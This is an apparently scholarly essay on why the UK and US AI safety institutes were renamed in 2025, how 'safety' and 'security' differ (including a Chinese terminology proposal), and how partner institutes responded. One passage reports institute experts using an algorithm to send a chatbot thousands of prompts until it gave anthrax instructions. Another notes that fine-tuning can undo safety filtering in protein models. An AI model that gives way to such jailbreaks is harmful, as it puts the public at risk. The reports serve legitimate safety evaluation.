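Rachovitsa's main subject is Britain's influence abroad. She credits the country with much of the framework for international work on AI safety: the Bletchley summit, the International AI Safety Report, and a type of institute that seven other countries had since set up. Britain also helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. She describes a "sharp turn" in 2025, when Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration and then renamed its institute, and interprets both decisions as alignment with new American priorities.

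The shift matters to partners because they cannot easily replace what Britain provides. Rachovitsa calls the British institute the only well-resourced one, and Japan's much smaller institute could hardly take over work that Britain stopped doing. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, no other independent body has matched the British institute's access to unreleased models. That may be an exaggeration, since Seth and Sankarapu report that private testers such as METR and Apollo Research have similar access. But these testers are also mostly American or British, and Seth and Sankarapu warn against leaving verification to a few institutions in English-speaking countries.

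The official texts give this part of the argument some support. In 2023 the British government promised to make the institute's work "available to the world" and, where it was safe, to share its findings with other countries where companies would deploy advanced models. In Munich, Kyle offered to share test results only with Britain's allies, a smaller group than the countries where people use advanced AI. He did not say which countries counted as allies, so a partner such as Kenya could not have told from the speech whether it would receive the results.

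The public may also have less of a say. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute. One of its tests, taken from political theory, is whether the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. The renaming did poorly by that standard, since Kyle announced the change before he sent Parliament his statement.

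Carvão and colleagues make a similar complaint about the United States. They analysed 10,068 public comments on the White House's plan for AI and found that about 94 per cent of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The respondents chose to comment, and they were commenting on AI policy in general, so the figure is poor evidence of what Americans thought about the center. It does suggest that the organised groups who took part wanted something different from what Lutnick announced.

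None of this establishes that partners would narrow their own work. A country that depends on Britain for tests of biological risk might continue its own research on discrimination, or start some because Britain had stopped. Rachovitsa doesn't predict imitation. She ends with the question of whether other states will step up, and reports that the Network had rejected a British and American proposal to change its name. (It adopted a new one in December 2025, after she wrote.)

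### Whether the work follows the name

One reply to the critics is that the British institute had studied weapons and cyber risks since its founding. According to its founding paper, a state institute should do this work because only governments can run tests related to national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. If these subjects were already central, a name that mentioned them need not have changed what any researcher worked on.

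The reply is much weaker on bias. The UK government's press release quoted Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little on bias, and the grant applications that Meyer mentioned suggest that it had at least planned to do more. However, Kyle could have renamed the institute without dropping bias, or the reverse, and staff would have learned of the decision on bias from his statement whatever the institute was called.

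In the United States, the name was an even less reliable guide to the institute's agenda. The draft that Axios described kept the word "safety" and most of the institute's responsibilities. Axios also noted that the institute had been left out of the Paris summit in February. Its international role had therefore begun to shrink almost four months before it was renamed, so the new name cannot have been the cause.

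Rachovitsa gives some evidence that official vocabulary reaches researchers. She reports that NIST told scientists who work with the center to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them. The instruction could affect who applies and what they offer to study. She also observes that the British institute's public material now uses "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts", and she suspects that the new phrase reflects a loss of content.

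But a subject can stay on the agenda under a different name. The AI Security Institute now lists alignment as an example of its research and describes it as the question of how reliably AI systems behave as intended. This is close to the work on malfunction that the Center for AI Policy expected the institute to neglect. The examples do not include bias or discrimination. They also don't show how many people work on each topic, so they are not enough to determine whether the institute's attention shifted.

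### What the view predicts

If the critics are right, the British institute will have published less after February 2025 on harms that nobody causes deliberately. Privacy and psychological harm are better tests of this than bias, because Kyle openly excluded bias but left the status of the other two open. The critics' view also implies that research on unreliable systems and loss of control shrank relative to research on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. If they are right about the American center, it will have concentrated on what adversaries could do with AI and paid little attention to faults that nobody exploits.

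If this view is right, partners should have moved in the same direction, especially those that depended on British or American testing. They would drop discrimination and reliability from their research plans, and joint tests would increasingly deal with misuse. Partners that were not British allies would also see fewer results. Partners that kept discrimination and reliability, or took them up because Britain had dropped them, would be evidence against the view. A partner that dropped them before February 2025 would not support it, since the renamings could not have been the reason.

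## The view that the new names described existing work

People who saw continuity in 2025 pointed to how much the institutes had already worked on deliberate harm under their old names, while critics of the renamings assumed that "security" left out something "safety" had included. On the continuity view, Kyle's new name drew attention to one existing part of the British institute's work, and Lutnick removed a word from the American name but left the testing in place. If so, partner countries would have had little to explain at home.

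### What "safety" meant to the institutes

The best support for this view is the glossary of the British institute's founding paper, which defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental". The UK government's definition therefore covered both a terrorist who used a model to plan an attack and a model that failed unexpectedly. Foreign governments encountered the same usage at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where misuse was one of the two main subjects.

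Researchers had not always used the word "safety" so broadly. Lin and colleagues note that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a foundational paper by Amodei and others, was about accidents and treated security as a separate but closely related field. The claim that AI safety always included misuse is therefore true of the institutes, which date from 2023, but not of the research field they were named after.

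The glossary supports the new British name less well. It defined AI security much as Lin and colleagues do, as protecting AI systems from attackers, so a request for help with a weapon need not fall under that definition. By the government's 2023 definitions, the old name described the institute's work on weapons better than the new one does.

Kyle's claim that the new name "better reflects" the work therefore depends on taking "security" to mean national security. Specialists have also widened the term, though not that far. *AI Security Priorities* says its meaning has shifted dramatically over the past decade and now includes tests of whether a model adds to the risk of cyber-attacks. But the agenda is still mainly about the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, and it treats the national security sense as a further extension that some people make.

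### Who argued for continuity

Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said in the UK government's press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". He had led the team since before it became an institute and knew its work well, but he was also helping to announce a government decision. According to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 paper *National Institutions for AI Safety*, the team had already gone by three names (Foundation Model Taskforce, Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute) while its purpose stayed the same.

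Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, commented on both renamings. In February, MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, as saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson was calling for the work to continue more than reporting that it was continuing. He also argued that safety and security "go hand in hand", since a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe.

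He was more definite in June. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted him welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He attributed that continuation to support from both parties, industry and the public. In the same statement he asked Congress to give the center enough money and authority, which gave his group some reason to stress that the center's work was familiar and widely supported.

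ARI's February statement also mentions a bill to rename the American institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in late 2024, so a proposal to remove "safety" from the name existed before Vance spoke in Paris.

Reporters who cover the US government reached similar conclusions. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's primary role "appears to be more or less the same", because it would still evaluate AI systems and be industry's main contact in government. But the article saw the new name as a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development, and noted that the administration had not yet published its AI Action Plan. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) expected the body to pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems while continuing to check their safety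 and vulnerabilities.

Carson and the reporters commented on the announcement in the week it appeared, before the renamed center had done anything. They could compare only officials' stated plans for the old institute with Lutnick's stated plans for the new center.

### The remits side by side

The American institute's founding announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), is of little use for such a comparison because it refers to "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" without naming any weapon or type of attack. The memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden signed in October 2024 is more useful because it lists the institute's tasks in detail.

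The table compares that list with Lutnick's statement, and the British founding paper with the British texts of February 2025.

| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, October 2024 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Cyber-attack | Included | Included | Included | Included |
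| Loss of control | Included | Included, except in the press release | Included, as "system autonomy" | Not mentioned |
| Societal harm | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological harm | Bias and discrimination ruled out, the rest not mentioned | Bias, discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Added | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
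| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Models from any country | Not mentioned | Adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors |

Weapons and cyber-attacks appear in all four columns, which is consistent with the continuity view. The two American texts also share some wording. In 2024 Biden told the institute to lead voluntary, unclassified "safety testing" for risks related to "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy". In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce, under Lutnick, gave the first three as examples for the center, in the same order, but called the work evaluation for national security.

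The center also kept the institute's role as industry's main point of contact. The institute already had that role under the memorandum about five months before OpenAI proposed a single "front door" for AI companies. At least for this role, the timing weakens the suggestion by Carvão and his colleagues that the center's priorities followed OpenAI's.

Lutnick's list omitted system autonomy, the fourth item on Biden's. The memorandum had asked for tests of whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour by itself, or automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. Lutnick's list gave only examples, so it doesn't rule out such tests, but an official who thought loss of control speculative could cite his focus on "demonstrable" risks to exclude them.

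Tests for risks to civil rights disappeared too. Biden's memorandum called for them only "as appropriate", and described the institute's tasks as consistent with his executive order on AI. Trump repealed that order in January 2025, so this work may have lost its official backing months before the institute's name changed. In the memorandum, Biden also asked the institute to advise developers on societal risks such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Because these are deliberate acts, a center for security could easily have kept this task.

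The British column shows more continuity on loss of control and less on societal harm. Before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute described its "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with an AI system's help with what they can do using existing tools, such as an internet search. The difference is the model's contribution to, say, an attempt to make a weapon. The institute also tested AI agents, systems that can make longer plans and use tools with some independence, because more autonomy brings more potential for harm. Neither kind of test depends on whether the institute calls its subject safety or security.

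But the same paper named societal impacts as one of three key areas of risk. Within its first year, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as a research director to lead that work. It probably would not have appointed a research director for a subject it had mentioned only for completeness. The Independent gave a fair account, reporting that crime and security were already in the remit, along with wider societal impacts, autonomous AI and the effectiveness of safety measures. Hogarth's statement accurately describes part of the institute's work but leaves out its research on societal impacts.

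The work on fraud and child sexual abuse also complicates his statement, because it fits a name with "security" in it but was only beginning.

Partners had not agreed to any of these lists. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) did not mention weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control or particular societal harms in its mission statement. Its members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries, "in line with our mandates". They also wrote of promoting "AI safety, security, inclusivity, and trust", so they were already using the word "security" together before the renaming. Britain could change its mandate without breaking any commitment in the statement, and a partner could keep bias on its agenda without contradicting Britain.

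### A partner with one word for both ideas

None of the people quoted above made an argument from language, but one would help their case. Chinese ordinarily uses one word for both safety and security. A ministry working in such a language might use that word in its research plan for biological weapons, unreliable software and biased decisions alike. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" would not alter the ministry's wording or its plan, because the ministry never had a separate "safety" agenda.

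A new English name doesn't oblige anyone abroad to drop a project, but it is a mistake to treat one word as one idea. Chinese engineers can distinguish between fields that share the root *anquan*, much as English speakers can tell a mother's brother from a father's brother though they call both "uncle". The English text of Zhao's proposal, *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), lists several of these fields, including cybersecurity and functional safety, which deals with what happens when part of a machine fails. A carmaker needs people who make sure that the brakes work and people who keep hackers out of the software, whatever it calls their departments. A ministry could likewise have separate teams and budgets for accidents and attacks, and could cut either one.

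An institute can also have a broad agenda without a single word that covers both safety and security. Japanese has separate words for the two, yet Japan's institute defines AI safety broadly. The British government also defined it broadly, in English, in 2023.

Kyle's exclusion of bias is a bigger problem for the argument, because it can be translated into Chinese or German without a word for safety or security. The ministry would learn from it that Britain had stopped work on a subject in the ministry's own plan, even if the institute's translated name looked the same. Officials who read only the name might go on expecting British help with bias, because the same word can mean safety or security.

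Defenders of continuity can reply that Kyle had left bias to other programmes in his department. That would be continuity for the government but not for the institute, and a foreign institute would have needed to find a new contact. In July 2026 the government announced a plan to scrap the department, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The Institute for Government, a British think tank, said science and innovation would go to the business department, digital matters to the culture department, and AI to the centre of government. This weakens the reply further, because someone abroad looking for Britain's work on bias would now have to find out which of the three had taken it over.

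### The OECD's description

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compares its members' policies, has a database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. An analyst's entry there, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), attributes the new name to "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". The analyst therefore saw the change as neither a narrowing nor simple continuity.

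According to the entry, Britain added AI-enabled cyber threats, offensive AI capabilities and the adversarial use of AI systems to the institute's original work on the safety of frontier models. Most of this was already in the founding paper. The entry mentions neither the real additions, on fraud and child sexual abuse, nor the exclusion of bias.

It also dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early. That date puts the change before the Paris summit and Vance's speech, so a reader who relied on it would have no reason to ask whether either had influenced the renaming. The analyst added the entry in July 2026, when the British texts were easy to find.

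Rost describes the same renaming as a move from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns. The two accounts differ partly because the OECD analyst wrote only about gains, while Rost stressed what the public had lost. The official texts partly support both accounts. The OECD entry is useful evidence of how an outside official understood the change, but it doesn't represent any partner government's position.

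### What should follow if the work continued

If this view is right about Britain, the institute's research on weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and loss of control should have continued through February 2025 with much the same methods. Work on loss of control is the most useful test, because critics expected it to shrink. Hogarth's stronger claim, that security was the focus from the start, also implies that the institute had little societal research to give up. That claim is wrong if Summerfield's programme was substantial and then closed or turned entirely to crime, even if the other research continued.

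If this view is right, the American center would have kept testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements, for roughly the risks on Biden's list. Tests of autonomy would be especially good evidence for the view, since Lutnick did not mention them. If the center instead spent most of its effort on adversaries' models or on opposing foreign regulation, its main work would be new.

If this view is right, partners should have changed very little. They would have kept their own names and research plans, continued joint tests with both bodies, and described the British and American work much as before. Their silence would fit this view, but it would fit private disapproval equally well. A project that a partner stopped, started or moved to another country because of the renamings would be much better evidence than silence.

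## The view that Chinese needs a separate word for security

Critics and defenders of the British renaming disagreed about what the institute would study. Zhao, the Wuhan University computer scientist who left both of the institute's names in English, was more interested in the words "safety" and "security". His paper, dated 15 May 2026, opens with the renaming to illustrate a distinction that Chinese engineers have trouble expressing in writing. He concludes that the words are "not interchangeable near-synonyms" in English-language policy and engineering, and asks his Chinese colleagues to stop translating both as *anquan*.

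This is one scholar's proposal, not China's official reading of the renaming. Zhao says in a footnote that his views do not represent any organisation he belongs to. He takes no position on whether Britain should have renamed its institute, and he does not discuss the American center.

### A second word for new writing

Zhao would keep 安全 (*anquan*) for safety and use 安保 (*anbao*), the existing word for protective security, for security in general. "AI safety" would remain 人工智能安全, and "AI security" would become 人工智能安保. He wants the change only in new papers, textbooks, glossaries and engineering documents. Laws, national standards and institutions would keep their official names, so China's Cybersecurity Law would still be the 网络安全法. An author writing about that law could note that the paper uses 网络安保 for cybersecurity.

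He thinks finding a new word for safety instead would be less workable, partly because standards for cars and industrial equipment already use 安全 in fixed terms such as 功能安全 ("functional safety"). But "cybersecurity" also has a fixed Chinese translation, so his scheme needs the explanatory notes.

Zhao also considered other words for security. 安防 (*anfang*) makes Chinese readers think of burglar alarms and video cameras, and 保密性 (*baomixing*) means only confidentiality. *Anbao* already appears in the Chinese for "security treaty" and combines easily with other words.

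A general word for security would also cover things such as buildings, supply chains and AI models, which the Chinese terms for information security and cybersecurity leave out. Even those specific terms are used inconsistently, as three Chinese vehicle standards have "cybersecurity" in their English titles but 信息安全 ("information security") in their Chinese ones.

He argues that without a settled word, engineers have to work out from context which kind of *anquan* a document means, and the distinction then doesn't reach course titles, checklists or database fields. He draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification, which describes how categories, once part of an organisation's routines, affect what its staff notice and record. He does not claim that Chinese researchers are unaware of the difference.

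### Which way the harm goes

Zhao distinguishes safety from security using a test from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. A problem is one of safety if the system might harm its surroundings, and one of security if threats in the surroundings might harm the system. For example, a car's vision software poses a safety risk because it may perform badly even when no part of it has broken. The same software would pose a security risk if an intruder could take it over remotely.

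Zhao accepts that this is not a complete definition. It often leads to the same classification as Lin and colleagues' distinction by intent, because attacks on systems are usually deliberate. The two approaches can differ over misuse, which is also deliberate but in which the harm goes from the system to the outside world.

Safety and security problems can also cause each other. A cyber-attack can make a train's brakes fail. An emergency maintenance password, which exists for safety, can give an attacker a way in.

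Zhao's main example concerns an automated car. Its manufacturer presents reviewers with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. Its central claim is that the manufacturer has measures for every hazardous scenario it has identified. The car receives software updates over the air and checks the digital signature on each one to confirm that it is genuine. An attacker bypasses this check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception software. The car might then fail to brake for a pedestrian it would previously have recognised.

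The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. Zhao fears that if the Chinese documents call both safety and security problems 安全问题 ("*anquan* problems"), the reviewers will ask only whether the manufacturer analysed the hazards thoroughly. They might not ask who could attack the car, whether the signature check works, or how the manufacturer protects its software supply chain.

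The example is hypothetical, and Zhao cites no real review in which the shared word caused such an oversight. Separate words also do not seem to be enough to prevent it, since English-speaking engineers still need reminding that safety depends on security. In 2013 Bloomfield and two colleagues published a paper with the slogan "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe" in its title, and Britain's National Protective Security Authority has since warned that a safety case which ignores security is incomplete. But the slogan also supports Zhao's argument, because a literal Chinese translation would use the same word for "secure" and "safe" (不安全，就不安全, "if it's not *anquan*, it's not *anquan*").

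### Objections to *anbao*

The most serious objection, in Zhao's view, is that Chinese usage has already settled. *Anquan* is in the names of laws, standards, academic disciplines and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that authors can begin with new documents, and that the spread of the old terms makes the problem more urgent. An ambiguity that a speaker could clear up in conversation remains in a database field. He expects *anbao* to disappear if it doesn't make communication easier. In the meantime, students would have to learn one word from the law and another from papers about it. Zhao tries to reduce this difficulty by inviting authors to cite his paper instead of repeating the explanation.

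Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao agrees, but points out that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. He even considers the word's association with public order an advantage, because security engineers protect organisations and society as well as data. Attacks on cars, factories and power grids affect the public directly.

Zhao argues that safety and security need separate words even though they affect each other so much. He compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which are closely connected but which doctors still need separate words for. He also cites a framework by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, in which safety and security specialists do their own work and exchange information through agreed procedures. His argument is good, because nobody can explain how the attack on the car defeats the safety case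 without distinguishing the security problem from the safety problem.

### The British institute as a test case

Zhao's paper opens with the renaming, which illustrates his distinction poorly. His glossary defines AI security as the ability of models, data and the systems around them to resist threats, misuse and attack. But the examples Kyle gave the Commons committee, from weapons to fraud, were all uses of AI against people, which may leave the AI system itself unharmed. These would be safety problems by Zhao's test, and he puts "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a system under safety. By his standard, the British institute's original name was accurate and the new one is less so.

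Some of the institute's work does fit Zhao's idea of security. A New York Times article in The Indian Express describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. This was an attack on the chatbot's safeguards, and such an attack could harm the public. The security failure would disprove a claim that the chatbot was safe, much as the false update does in Zhao's example of the car.

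Other work is harder to classify. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that developers could make protein models whose weights anyone can download less dangerous by filtering their training data. However, a user could potentially undo the effect of the filtering with further training. That user would have disabled a safeguard without breaking into anyone's computer.

The result of Zhao's test depends largely on what counts as the "system". Zhao usually means a piece of technology, such as a car or an AI model, while Kyle seems to have been thinking of the country and its people. The table shows the test applied under each reading, though Zhao does not classify the institute's work himself.

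| Subject | If the system is the AI model | If the system is the country |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or fraud | Safety, because the model contributes to harm outside it | Security, because someone uses AI against the country or its people |
| Getting round a model's refusals | Security, because someone attacks the model's safeguards | Security, if it is a step towards such an attack |
| Loss of control | Safety, because the model may harm people | Security, if an AI system can count as a threat |
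| Biased decisions | Safety, because the model harms the people it assesses | Hard to call security, because often nobody is attacking |

If the country counts as the system, the test matches Kyle's choices quite well, including his exclusion of bias. So the new British name reflects a distinction between safety and security, but not the one Zhao wants Chinese engineers to adopt.

Zhao may make the renaming look simpler than it was, because he cites only the press release from Kyle's department, DSIT (2025). He doesn't cite Kyle's later claim to Parliament that the institute's priorities were the same as before. If the same priorities could be described as either "safety" or "security", British ministers were treating the two words as more interchangeable than Zhao suggests. But his proposal doesn't depend on this example, since the case for separate terms in engineering rests on the standards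 and on the car.

Translating "security" as *anbao* would make the renaming visible in Chinese, as in AI安全研究院更名为AI安保研究院. But readers would probably imagine an institute that guards AI systems, or perhaps buildings. The new name would also lose *anquan*, which links it to the Chinese term for national security.

### Other comment in Chinese

A limited search found no other Chinese-language commentary on either renaming from policy institutes or the press. The search did not cover individual newspapers in mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore, so such commentary may well exist. So far, there is no evidence of whether other Chinese specialists agree with Zhao.

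*AI Safety in China #19*, an English-language newsletter from the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, covers the first three months of 2025. Its account of the Paris summit does not mention that Britain renamed its institute three days later.

Concordia AI also reports two examples from those months of how Chinese officials group these subjects. In January, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft plan that included standards on both the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and loss of control. On 28 February, the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held a study session that placed AI risks under public security, along with natural disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Officials could put accidents and attacks under one heading and still list them separately. The shared word may therefore cause less trouble in lists of policy priorities than in the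 engineering reviews that worry Zhao.

China's counterpart to the safety institutes used the English word "security" before Britain did. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched at the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, quotes the English website on which the association called its foreign counterparts "AI security research institutions" eight days before the British renaming. The wording was probably just a translation of *anquan*, since the British and American institutes both still had "safety" in their names.

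According to DigiChina, *anquan* also has political weight in China because President Xi Jinping often speaks of balancing it with development. The association's name includes both ideas. This gives Chinese institutions a reason to keep using *anquan* even where *anbao* would be more precise. Zhao does not address this reason.

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw the renamed American center's uncertain future and the administration's emphasis on AI opportunity over safety as possible obstacles to CnAISDA's dealings with the United States. This was an American assessment rather than a Chinese complaint, and the difficulty it described would be the same whatever the center was called in Chinese.

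## How partner institutes responded

When the renamings took place, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had eight members besides Britain and the United States: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Not all of them had an AI safety institute, and the Network's 2024 mission statement also lists "government mandated offices" among its founders. The sharpest known response from any of the eight was about the Network's name.

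When the Network's members met in Vancouver in July 2025, the Americans proposed replacing "Safety" in its name with "Standards", and the British proposed "Security". Each word came from the new name of that country's own institute. The British government had not asked its partners to rename anything in February. Japan, Singapore and South Korea opposed the change, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

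The director of the Korean institute confirmed the outcome to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. He said members had discussed a new name after the British and American changes but had not approved it because some objected. Only THE AI lists the three objectors, and its article contains errors, such as putting the Paris summit in May instead of February and calling the American center the "AI Standards Institute". But the list is probably right, because the outlet also interviewed the Korean director, who had been in Vancouver.

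THE AI gave no reasons for the opposition. Language is an unlikely reason, because Japanese and Korean can both express the British change and Singapore's government works in English. All three countries had an AI safety institute, and if the Network had been renamed for "security" or "standards", they would have had to explain at home why their institutes' names no longer matched it. They may also have disagreed with the change in substance. The same meeting chose Oliver Ilott, the director of the British institute, as the Network's next chair, so they were not rejecting British leadership.

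In December the members of the global AI safety group agreed on a name without "safety". The Korean director attributed the change to a need to realign priorities, according to MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*. The objectors may have disliked the two proposed replacements more than they valued the word "safety".

### Japan treats security as a part of safety

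The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) was still using that English name on its slides in August 2025, after both renamings. It kept the Japanese equivalent in its annual report of March 2026. On the first page of that report, Japan AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people have secured several things, on the basis of a human-centred approach:

- safety and fairness, to reduce the social risks of using AI, including physical, psychological and economic risks;
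- privacy, to prevent the improper use of personal information;
- security, to deal with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside;
- transparency, so that people can verify a system and receive suitable information about it.

In English, this definition uses "safety" for both the whole subject and its first component, but the Japanese version uses two words, the English loanword セーフティ (*sēfuti*) for the whole subject and the native word 安全性 (*anzensei*) for the narrower quality. Security is another component, so under this definition Britain replaced the name of the whole subject with the name of one part of it. Japan AISI does not draw that conclusion, but its definition supports the critics' argument about narrowing more than British usage does.

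Japan's definition does not match Kyle's list well. It includes fairness, whereas Kyle told Parliament that his institute's work did not centre on bias. It also uses "security" to mean protecting AI systems, so a request for help with a biological weapon would fit better under the physical risks in the first item. Japan could therefore work on almost everything Kyle wanted to emphasise without renaming its institute or changing its definition.

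Japan AISI describes the American idea of AI safety as having grown to include national security. The critics give nearly the opposite account, that national security displaced other subjects. Japan AISI does not mention the new American name here or say when the scope grew. President Biden had already assigned the American institute national security tests in 2024, so Japan AISI may be describing a change that began before the renaming.

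The institute still writes "US AISI" in the same report. It probably knew about the American renaming, since it describes how the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST work together on AI safety, and it records the Network's new name of December 2025. Yet it still calls the group the "AISI international network", even when it discusses plans for the future. Using one label for all such bodies has practical advantages when the official names keep changing. By November 2026 the American center had another new name, CAISSI, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026).

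### The Japanese meetings on AI security

Japan's institute used its four meetings on AI security to work out what that unsettled term covers. It invited experts from government, industry and universities in February, July and October 2025 and January 2026. From the second meeting, 11 information technology trade associations also took part, according to Japan AISI.

The experts discussed both AI systems and the social systems that contain them, including how to assess the weaknesses they found. For example, a railway might use AI to decide which trains need repair. Protecting the AI system includes stopping an intruder from altering the model. To study the social system, researchers would also need to find out how, and how badly, deceiving the model could harm the railway. This scope is wider than ordinary computer security but still far from Kyle's list of weapons, fraud and child sexual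 abuse.

The first meeting took place in the same month as the British renaming, but Japan AISI does not connect the two, and a government body would normally need more than a few days to assemble such a group. The institute also had other reasons to be interested in security. One of the six teams in its secretariat deals with security, and the ministries and agencies that coordinate its policy include the National Security Secretariat, the national cybersecurity office, the police and the defence ministry. In March 2025 the institute published a survey of known attacks on AI systems, which a group on AI security at the communications ministry then used as a reference.

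Meanwhile, the institute was extending its work beyond what "security" suggests. It had previously concentrated on how AI affects the people who use it directly, but in October 2025 it published a study of AI's effects on society. In the coming years, it wants to develop the ability to evaluate the misuse of frontier models, and to collect information about AI incidents as part of its work on cyber-attack and defence. It also intends to give the government technical support on deepfakes and copyright.

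The critics' view implied that partners would narrow their own work after Britain and the United States narrowed theirs. Japan's plans are only moderately strong evidence against this. Japan AISI's definition of AI safety includes fairness, but that does not show how many of its staff, only about 30 in total, worked on fairness. The cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the staff at once, so the institute may have been able to add work on misuse without dropping other work. In discussing why the scope of AI safety might change in future, Japan AISI mentions AI agents and robots but not the names or priorities of foreign institutes.

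Japan also kept learning from the United States. Japan AISI worked with an American research company to study how American organisations, mainly in finance, combine AI governance with cybersecurity risk management, and shared the results with Japanese ministries. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Japan AISI also says Japan should watch how the US government works with companies and look for similar arrangements of its own.

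### What the Korean director said about the new names

Within two days of Lutnick's announcement, Kim Myuhng-joo, who directs South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told Yoo (2025), in *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*, that he expected the American change to have no major effect on the Network. He thought the Trump administration intended to go on leading international work on safety and trust while promoting innovation. The Korean press interpreted the change quite differently. On 5 June 2025, the same day Kim spoke to Yoo, ZDNet Korea asked in a headline whether Trump-style deregulation was starting in earnest.

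Kim based part of this on the word "Center". He thought the new name placed the American body at the center of the global network of institutes and showed that Washington wanted to keep or strengthen its dominance. He was probably reading too much into a common word for a government office. But he was right about the ambition, because Lutnick did say in his statement that the center should help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Kim saw the change as a bid for leadership, while many American and European critics saw it as a retreat.

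A month later, Kim spoke to Yoo (2025) before the Vancouver meeting. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* reported that the British and American changes had stirred speculation about where the Network was heading. After the meeting, Kim was reassuring again. Yoo wrote that the members had agreed that their increasingly different approaches should not weaken their determination to work together on "safety and security". Kim also praised Britain to THE AI for leading joint tests, and said that South Korea planned to take a more active part in them.

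These remarks fit the view that the work continued under new names, but Kim had reason to be diplomatic, because his small institute had much to gain from joint tests with larger ones. It had only six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British figure may exaggerate the gap, because Japan's institute puts the whole British staff at about 200.

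South Korea also needs British and American help to get access to unreleased models. The director of its AI safety institute, Kim, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that companies do not invite an institute to test an unreleased model just because it wants to (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). Kim said South Korea would have to obtain access through diplomacy and regulation as well as by improving its tests. A public dispute with Britain or the United States over the renaming would have done little to help.

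### An American-sponsored workshop in Seoul

In February 2026 Kim's institute held a workshop on AI security with RAND and MITRE. The US State Department sponsored it, nearly nine months after the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the American institute's name. About 60 people attended, from 17 companies and four other organisations, including the Korean foreign ministry. The workshop's title used 보안 ("security" in the technical sense), though the Korean institute still had 안전 ("safety") in its own name.

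Most participants were from business, and the speakers had prepared for that audience. RAND's team presented AI security as a way to manage business risk and protect a company's competitive advantage and its customers' trust. This differs from national security and, to a lesser degree, from cybersecurity. Karen Schwindt, a policy analyst at RAND, divided the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and operation, and explained which threats and protective measures belong to each stage. She warned that an early failure could cause a serious breakdown in operation.

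Some of these measures also guard against accidents. Schwindt recommended regularly monitoring systems in operation for declines in performance, which can happen without an attack. MITRE's speaker presented ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods drawn from real intrusions. The speaker also presented a process for AI "assurance", in which a company repeatedly documents its system, assesses the risks, monitors the system, manages changes and verifies the results. These records would also be useful if the system failed without being attacked. The speaker said the process would let a system achieve its purpose while reducing potential threats.

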